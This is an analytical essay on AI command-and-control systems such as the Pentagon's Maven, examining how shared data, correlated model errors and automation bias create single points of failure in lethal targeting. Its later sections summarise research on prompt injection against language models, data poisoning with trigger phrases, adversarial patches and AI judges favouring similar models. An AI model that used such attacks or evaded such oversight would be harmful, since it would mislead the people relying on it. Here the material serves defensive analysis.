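# Command-and-control AI as a single point of failure in lethal decisions

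## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Command and control means directing armed forces by finding out where everyone is, deciding what to do, giving orders and learning the results. Several armed forces, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, now do part of this work with software that uses AI to merge sensor data and intelligence, propose targets and rank ways of attacking them. People still approve the strikes, but the analyst who checks a target, the lawyer who advises on it and the commander who approves it may all be looking at the same machine-made display, so an error in it would affect all three.

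Engineers call a component of this sort a single point of failure. If it fails, the whole process fails, because it has no independent backup. Even half a dozen people in the process do not provide one if they all rely on that component to know what is in the target area.

The component at issue is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). An older system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, and the same input always gave the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang use the word "support" with some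 reluctance because it assumes that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision, and they see many cases where the software appears to weaken that role.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Autonomous weapons act only when forces carry out an attack, while decision-support systems can shape the choice of target long before that. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills people only if somebody acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can be less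 clear in practice, depending on how a force uses the system. A person's value as a safeguard against such mistakes depends on what that person does and can see.

### One planned strike, step by step

Suppose US planners suspect a warehouse on the edge of a town of storing missile parts. Their next steps broadly follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for targeting by forces from more than one service. It covers planned targets like this one and targets of opportunity, which staffs handle with a compressed version of the same steps. Staffs now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

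In the first step, collection, intelligence staff request drone flights, satellite images or intercepted communications that might show what the warehouse is for. Analysts used to watch the footage themselves, but in Iraq and Afghanistan there was far more than they could watch. Some drone footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models now label objects of interest in the images first, and an analyst then reviews the labels.

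If the evidence looks good enough, an analyst opens an electronic target folder, a set of web pages that holds the intelligence, imagery, planning notes and legal notes for one target under its own identification number. The folder draws on a national database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which in 2018 was the Modernized Integrated Database. It held every target list and the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. People kept the database up to date. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a particular code could create, change or delete records in its controlled part, and other producers had to send in a request.

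That arrangement guards against careless edits more than against neglect. If the warehouse became a clinic five years ago and nobody with the right code recorded the change, the folder is wrong, and the no-strike list in the same database probably also lacks the clinic. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the database did not meet current needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency expected its successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, to be fully working in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. The agency planned to retire the old database after that, when it would be more than 30 years old.

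Next, someone has to combine the video, the radar returns, the intercepts, the folder and the positions of friendly troops. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that 97 percent of the time was spent gathering the data and about 3 percent analysing it. Maven merges the feeds onto one map. The military calls this a common operating picture, the single shared display of forces, targets and events that a command works from.

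The warehouse is now a candidate, and there are two checks before it can join the target list. One is vetting, in which the intelligence agencies give an opinion on whether the building is what the folder describes. Vetting is perhaps the most likely of all the checks to bring in outside evidence, but it is optional and the agencies' opinion does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The other check, validation, applies to every candidate. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

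Target nomination comes next. A nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a person, place or object. Each part of the force sends in its nominations, and staff merge them into one prioritized list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how planners of air operations have done most of this in Excel and PowerPoint, with different headquarters holding different versions. It recommends a single data platform instead, because version errors can get civilians or friendly troops killed. The case is good, but a disagreement between two spreadsheets gives somebody a reason to look again, and a single platform removes that reason.

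Specialists then work out which munition would destroy the warehouse, and trained and certified staff use a standard method to estimate the likely civilian casualties. Programs were already suggesting pairings of weapon and aircraft in 2018, and Maven now ranks the units that could carry out the strike. The Joint Chiefs do not allow the casualty estimate alone to decide whether to strike, and commanders must refer a target to the Secretary of Defense or the President if they expect the harm to exceed a set threshold. Someone must also establish positive identification, which means confirming from observed visual or electronic characteristics that the object in the sights is the listed target.

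A military lawyer advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs want a lawyer immediately available at every level of command. Software seems to have entered this step least. The six baseline capabilities Palantir lists for Maven, from target management to generative AI, do not include legal review of strikes. But the lawyer still relies on the folder and the display for the facts of the case.

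The joint force commander accepts, rejects or amends the prioritised list, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, found that a strike request can travel up the chain of command inside the software.

Orders then go out. For aircraft, the cycle from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions takes 72 hours because planners must match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. For artillery, once a person has given approval, Maven can send the target data and fire orders straight to the firing units, so nobody has to retype them. The force must still cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful objective.

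After a strike, analysts study imagery and mission reports to judge what it destroyed and whether to repeat it. Maven can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an account of the US air campaign that began in February 2026. The system's record of one round of strikes thus becomes the starting point for the next.

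### What Maven is and how far it has spread

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, says in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that much of the fight for Drew Cukor, who led Maven, was to bypass the intelligence staffs and deliver AI directly to the people who run operations. There were good reasons to do this, since useful intelligence had often arrived late or not at all in the previous two wars. But it also leaves fewer people who review the raw data before a strike and can object.

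Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed data from 179 sources into its copy of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS the number has since grown considerably. The data sources include drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Officials say the text alone comes to about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

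The user sees a map. Yellow boxes mark possible targets that the vision models have found in live video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target, and the system proposes nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users could then ask questions in ordinary language, request possible courses of action, look for patterns across thousands of detections over time, or get a list of radar stations, for example, ranked by importance. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled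 the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

The best-known evidence of Maven's effect comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures only efficiency. The CSIS analysts write that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but they give no error rates that would let a reader check the claim.

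The system has spread fast. The corps' first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By May 2024 the Pentagon was paying to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had about 20,000 users. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences, and in September a senior official put the number of users at over 100,000, twice the January figure (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps, which had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, opened the system to all its commands.

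Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). He also described its move into logistics, force readiness and budget data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Nobody has published a list of the replaced systems, so it is hard to know how many of them gave a commander a second view of the same facts.

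Other countries have comparable systems. Ukraine uses Delta, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. The three differ a good deal, but each draws on intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets.

### Why an approval does not show that anyone judged

US commanders insist that people will always make the final decision on what to strike. This may well be literally true, but a person can make that decision without understanding the AI's recommendation. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience and cannot show how common the habit is.

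Suppose an AI system sends two officers 100 target nominations each, five of them wrong. One officer reads the evidence and refuses four of the five, while the other approves everything. Both approve the 95 sound targets, so a signature on one of those is not evidence that the officer checked it. Their records differ only on the wrong nominations. To refuse for good reason, an officer needs time, the authority to say no, and some evidence beyond the recommendation itself. An officer who lacks any of these becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a passive approver.

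Psychologists use the terms automation complacency and automation bias for two kinds of overreliance on machines. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A glance may be enough for a spelling checker that errs once in a thousand words, but it is far too little for a target list with the same error rate. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, an officer might approve the warehouse because Maven ranked it highly, or fail to notice the ambulances outside because no warning appeared.

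People also make the opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. A commander who ignores a correct warning that a building is a school and follows a hunch can do as much harm as one who trusts a false identification. Teaching officers to distrust the software therefore does little on its own, because they also need a way to tell when to distrust it.

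### Three ways the shared system can fail

A system that everyone depends on can fail because its picture of the situation is wrong, because an enemy has deceived it, or because it is unavailable when needed.

A command system's picture of the battlefield can be wrong without enemy interference. A record goes out of date, a model mistakes a water tank for a fuel tank, or a feed carries old information that looks new. The Joint Chiefs gave a modest example in 2018. Weather data that passes automatically between machines may reach a planner who does not know its weaknesses or whether a weather specialist has checked it, and who then makes a risky decision based on expired information. Klare considers outdated intelligence the most likely cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Such errors are hard to notice because the display looks the same as when it is right.

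Deception looks the same to the operator as an accidental error, but the enemy has chosen the error. A dummy launcher, a false radio signal or tampered data can make the system report a target where there is none, or miss one that exists. Some accidental errors will be absurd enough for a person to catch. An enemy who understands the system will prefer plausible errors and time them for when they matter most.

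Jamming, a cut network link, a software fault or a dispute with a supplier can take the display away, and everyone notices when that happens. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified networks and could not easily switch to other models. The danger comes from what people do after an outage rather than from the outage itself, since a cell of 20 cannot suddenly do by hand what once took 2,000 people, and the older systems they might have gone back to may no longer be running.

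## How many sources become one

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners, working without AI, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The target had passed checks against several databases, but they all relied on the same wrong information.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the intended target's street address but needed coordinates, and worked them out from three maps with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. The coordinates were about 300 metres off. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called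 circular because it could not reveal the original error. Staff also looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy had it at an address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. Tenet called the process "susceptible to a single point of data base failure".

How much protection Maven's 179 data sources give against this sort of error depends on how many of them trace back to separate observations.

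### How one observation turns into many reports

Some feeds share a database. Suppose a warehouse is now a clinic, but the target folder, the map label and the no-strike list all rely on the same outdated record. A lawyer who checks the folder against the list won't find the error, because both contain it. Fresh drone video doesn't come from the database, but the map label can still affect how an analyst interprets it. An analyst who has seen the words "missile storage" on the map may well mistake an ambulance for a delivery van.

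Other feeds repeat the same report. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, virtually all the US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The presidential commission that investigated the failure also reviewed the short daily articles the agencies wrote for the president. Its *Case Study* of Iraq concludes that a steady run of articles on one topic gave the impression of confirming evidence, even when they all came from the same source.

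Copies of a report can also stay in use after its source is discredited. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a report once they knew its source was a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council included claims from another informant, whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. A shared system could make recalls much easier if it links each copy to the original. Otherwise, somebody has to find every summary, map label and target folder that used the report.

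Summaries often lose the link between a claim and its source. The president's articles were so brief that they had little room for doubts, and the headlines had none. Much the same happened with the Belgrade target. The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The package sent to the military included no warning that the location was approximate, so the reviewers there assumed it was accurate. A language model that condenses thousands of messages could easily leave out such details too. If three messages all pass on the same intercepted phone call, the model could accurately write "multiple reports indicate", but this would mislead readers into thinking there was more than one source.

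Engineers who build sensor networks call it "data incest" or "rumour propagation" when a network counts the same measurement more than once. Suppose station A estimates a vehicle's position to within 100 metres and sends the estimate to station B, which has not seen the vehicle. B sends it back. If A's software takes this for a second, independent measurement, the standard rule for merging measurements cuts the stated error to 71 metres. A sends the new estimate to B, which merges it with the original and gets 58 metres. When B returns that, A merges it with its own 71-metre estimate and gets 45. Neither station has measured the vehicle again, but if the exchange continues, the stated error shrinks towards zero, as *State Estimation* (2026) shows in a worked example of such a loop.

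*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes an exact fix. Each station tracks the pedigree of every item it sends or receives, meaning where the item came from and what has already gone into it. Before merging its estimate with another station's, it removes the information the two estimates have in common. This is straightforward in a simple network, such as one with a single route between any two stations, but harder in a headquarters where the same sighting can arrive by chat, by email and on a shared map.

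### What the copies do to the odds

The inputs in the next few calculations are invented for illustration and do not describe Maven or any other real system.

Suppose that one in ten buildings like the warehouse is a military site. A report now arrives that is nine times as likely to appear if the building is military as if it is civilian. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by nine:

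odds after the reports = odds before × 9^k

where k is the number of independent reports. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report brings them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second independent report brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%, and a third to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, k is still 1 and the probability is still 50%.

In both cases, the commander's screen may show three reports from three agencies. Over 100 strikes on such evidence, the force would hit about one civilian building if the reports were independent and about 50 if they were copies. The first figure assumes that, once we know what the building really is, an error in one report doesn't make an error in another more likely. Real reports will often fall between full independence and plain copying. For instance, two agencies may have separate informants who both heard the same gossip.

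The people who check a nomination can lose their independence in the same way. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards that were counted as separate, and reliability engineers estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each fail to catch 10% of wrong nominations. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same one 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now let a fraction β of each person's failures come from a cause that defeats everyone at once, such as a wrong entry on the shared display. For m checks that each fail with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

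βq + ((1 − β)q)^m

With β at one fifth, the probability that a wrong nomination gets past all three people is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2%. Of 1,000 wrong nominations, about 20 would get through, compared with one if the three people's errors were independent. A fourth person would cut the independent figure to 0.01% but leave the actual figure at about 2%, because the new person is looking at the same display.

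The model simplifies by assuming that all the checks are equally good and that a fault affects either one check or all of them. In reality, a stale record might fool the analyst and the lawyer but not a pilot who sees ambulances outside. Estimating β is the hardest part in practice, because it takes a long record of failures with investigated causes, and armed forces publish few such records.

Software offers a better-documented case. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch decision program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if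 the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification that all the programs were based on.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, and a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. Checks that are not fully independent are therefore worth having, but a force that multiplies their failure rates together will badly overrate them.

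The same question arises for data feeds. If n sources are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. With 150 feeds and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 150 / 30.8, or about five. Doubling the number of feeds to 300 barely changes it, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is five here. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise it to more than nine. A force that wants better evidence should therefore look for a source with different weaknesses before it buys more of the same.

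This formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, which will not be true of any real collection of feeds. A weather feed and a list of friendly positions have almost no errors in common, but neither contains information about what is in the warehouse. For any one target, only a handful of the 150 feeds may matter. The formula also gives the precision of an average, not the probability that a majority is right.

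The average correlation between sources can fall even as their majority decision becomes less reliable, because a low average can hide a small group of sources that all fail on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They altered the answer key for up to a fifth of the questions so that a group of judges with a common bias would be wrong together. The overall correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

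### Whether a second AI model restores independence

The Pentagon now has agreements with several suppliers of language models, so it could use one company's model to check another's. The benefit depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2025, though on exam questions and similar tests rather than on targeting.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and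 colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among more accurate models with a different measure. It also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, which is a weakness in a model used to check others.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each model was right over 90% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

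Larger panels of models add surprisingly little independent information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were worth about two independent votes. When they all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Groups of people were worth about twice as many independent votes, although the answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the questions.

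Forecasting is closer to intelligence work, and the reported correlation there is higher still. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions about future events to GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini, and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation comes from the method. If three models each give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, all three are off by 60 points in the same direction, even if each made its forecast independently. Because of this, and because the models are well out of date, I would not rely on the exact figure.

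The best evidence on the other side comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different developers solved each problem separately, and Liu took their most common answer. On one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, that answer was right 57% of the time, against 37% for the most common of 12 answers from a single model. Different models made different mistakes, so their votes for wrong answers were split while their votes for the right answer added up. The advantage was smaller in other subjects. All four models gave the same wrong answer to none of the competition problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions on a broad multiple-choice test.

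Targeting questions are probably more like the multiple-choice test than the mathematics. Models can get a mathematics problem wrong in many different ways, but "is this building military?" has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

A second model may be more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for voting on the answer. In Kohli's test, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed, but only 63% when any of them dissented. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98% of the questions. A person who looked into the dissent might have found the right answers that were outvoted.

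Choosing a less similar checker also helps, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Adding five of the small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than a majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

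A second model can catch the first one misreading the evidence, but not an error in a stale record that both models read. If the database lists a clinic as a warehouse, even a flawless model will report a warehouse. To catch the error, somebody has to get new evidence from outside the database, by sending a drone or asking a person who knows the street. Nuclear warning crews look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor for much the same reason.

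### What never reaches the screen

Software that sorts through more data than people can read must also leave most of it out. This danger is separate from the problems with reports the commander can see, because a reviewer can reject a bad nomination but won't know to ask about a fact the software omitted.

In the warehouse example, three independent reports raised the probability of a military site to 99%. Suppose a fourth report describes patients going in, which is nine times as likely if the building is civilian. That report would lower the probability to 90%, and most commanders would presumably want to know about the patients whatever the number. If the software ranks the report low because it does not look like a sign of military activity, the screen still shows 99%, even though nothing on it is false.

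In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the triage trap differs from automation bias, in which the commander can at least see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software has removed the alternatives before the commander looks, and the commander's only task is to approve the one that remains. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar point in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, writing that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

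The two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical may help them question a recommendation on the screen, but it does not tell them which of a million discarded items to retrieve. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when the software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

Talbert's evidence is thin, as the article more or less admits. The main example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system watched hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down, and the system ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches. An analyst later found him by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. But the analyst went back only because another sensor had suggested that the man was no longer in the building,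 and could do so only because the footage still existed.

When every office uses the same ranking software, the same item disappears for all of them. Staff officers have long decided which options a general sees, but several offices that filter by hand tend to discard different things, and a commander can ask them what they left out. A good software filter may well show a commander more of the relevant facts than a tired staff would.

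### The case for merging the data

The Belgrade strike also supports the case for fusion, the merging of data from many sources into one system. Some US officials knew that the Chinese embassy had moved, and several had visited it at the new address. A 1997 intelligence report mentioned the correct address in passing, but nobody entered the address in the databases. The people reviewing the target never came across this information, which would have stopped the strike.

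One intelligence officer nearly stopped the bombing. The officer heard about the nomination by chance, remembered that the supply agency's headquarters was a block from the chosen spot, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days beforehand. That evening the officer found information that supported the doubt, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course. By the time the officer reached Naples again, the aircraft was on its way. The people who answered thought the building might still be a legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

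A system that could search all of this material together might have found two addresses for the embassy and flagged the discrepancy, even if nobody had asked where the embassy was. Nobody thought to ask in 1999 because the planners were looking for a different building. The Minab school strike, where a relevant database was not connected to the targeting system, suggests that such gaps remain.

Fusion can also combine independent evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of intercepted conversations, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual movements. An error in one of these is unlikely to cause the same error in the others, so agreement among them is much stronger evidence than agreement among three databases.

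A system that merges sources can expose a contradiction or hide it, depending on how it handles the conflicting reports. If one source puts the headquarters at one end of a street and another puts it 300 metres away, software that averages the two will mark a third building. Software that keeps only the more confident report will hide the disagreement. It is more useful to show both locations, with the date and origin of each, and not choose between them until somebody has checked. Checking takes time, and Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is already eroding as targeting speeds up.

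## When the shared system is deceived or unavailable

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine built wooden decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and left them where Russian drones would find them. The cameras and radio links all worked properly, and the drones sent the decoys' positions to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least ten cruise missiles, John Hudson reported in the Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (2022).

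The decoys also made Russia's records inaccurate. A US diplomat told Hudson that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. A command system that uses damage reports to draw up the next target list would rely on those claims.

### How deception gets into the picture

Good test results don't protect a vision model against decoys. Suppose a model finds 90% of real launchers and almost never mistakes anything else for one. The enemy has ten launchers in the area and adds 30 decoys realistic enough that the model flags 90% of them too. It flags nine launchers and 27 decoys, so three-quarters of its detections are wrong, even though it recognises launchers as well as it did in testing.

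False signals can corrupt a system's measurements without changing the scene it observes. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and a stronger false signal can override them. In June 2017, at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk appeared to be at an airport more than 30 kilometres away, according to David Hambling's *Ships fooled in GPS spoofing attack suggest Russian cyberweapon* (2017) in New Scientist. The ships' receivers gave consistent positions because the same interference affected them all. The crews could tell that they were not at an airport, but they might not have noticed a shift of 300 metres, the size of the Belgrade error. A drone with that shift would attach the wrong coordinates to a clear picture.

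An enemy can also insert false data without touching a sensor. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base in the Black Sea. Live webcams showed both ships in harbour at Odesa, as H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (2021). The webcams provided independent verification, a check against evidence from outside the system that made the claim.

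Image-recognition models have weaknesses that people don't share. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) put specially designed printed patterns on or beside cars and photographed them from above. The detector became much worse at finding the cars, though a person would still have recognized them. Light, weather and distance can weaken the effect, so such patterns are less dependable in the field than in a laboratory.

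Cruder tricks can work too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a Pentagon trial in which eight Marines tried to reach a camera system undetected after it had learned to detect people. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted the whole way and two who hid under a cardboard box. This was one experimental system several years ago, and newer models would probably do better. But a commander who saw only the system's detections would have missed a box moving across open ground that anyone watching the video would have seen.

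Language models are open to a different kind of attack, because they read their instructions and their documents as one stream of text. A sentence that an enemy plants in a document can act as an instruction. Developers have built many defences against this and related attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each defence, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. An enemy trying to influence a model on a classified network would get far fewer attempts and little or no feedback. However, intelligence staff deliberately collect the enemy's messages and documents, so the model reads text that the enemy wrote.

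An enemy could also tamper with the text a model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase. About the same number worked on a small model and on one trained on over 20 times as much text. In the main test, the phrase made the model produce gibberish, which any user would notice. A subtle change in how a model ranks targets would be harder to plant and to find.

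A false launcher on a shared map misleads the analyst, the lawyer and the commander at once, and briefs can spread the error to people who never open the map. Officials often used Maven and its language models to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline.

However, a correction to a shared map also reaches everyone at once, and an enemy may have to fool several kinds of sensor if the system merges their data. A wooden decoy launcher looks real on video but has no hot engine, so merging the video with infrared images makes deception harder, as long as the software shows the analyst that the two disagree.

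### The Army's warning about its own network

An intruder inside the command system would not need a decoy. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype, warned that an enemy might get into the system and stay there unnoticed. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

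Chiulli wrote in an internal memo that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user, whatever their clearance, could open all the applications and data, and the system did not log their actions. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". In the memo, Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

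The missing log matters for targeting as well as for secrecy. If someone changed a building's entry, investigators might not be able to find out who did it, when, or which decisions relied on the change.

The Army replied that it had mitigated the risks. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of the process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These replies are plausible, since security reviews are meant to find flaws in prototypes, but they come from the organisations that Chiulli was criticising or that were selling the system.

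There was some better evidence by the summer of 2026, when the Army tested NGC2 in a simulated battle in the Mojave Desert. NGC2 by then combined more than 40 applications. Officials said that each first went through code scans and a risk assessment, and that monitoring software had automatically isolated one that was behaving strangely, according to Axios's *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Such monitoring is good at catching unusual software, but it would be less likely to catch a false report that someone entered normally through a valid account.

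Some soldiers in the same exercise temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of poor connections. Others kept maps on whiteboards, but only because they were still learning to use their tablets. As they get better with the tablets, they will have less reason to keep the whiteboards.

### Why it is hard to go back

A command that loses its software needs people, tools and practice to work without it. The command may have cut those people because the software did their work. Officers who stop plotting positions by hand get slower at it. Someone also has to keep the older tools running, with current data and valid accounts, even when nobody seems to need them.

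Armed forces have good reasons not to pay for duplicate systems, which are expensive and bring back the version errors that a single platform removes. The Army had been testing two versions of NGC2, one led by Anduril and one by Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and reassigned Lockheed to help with Anduril's version (DefenseScoop, 2026). This gives every unit compatible data but leaves the Army without a second version to switch to.

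### The dispute over Claude

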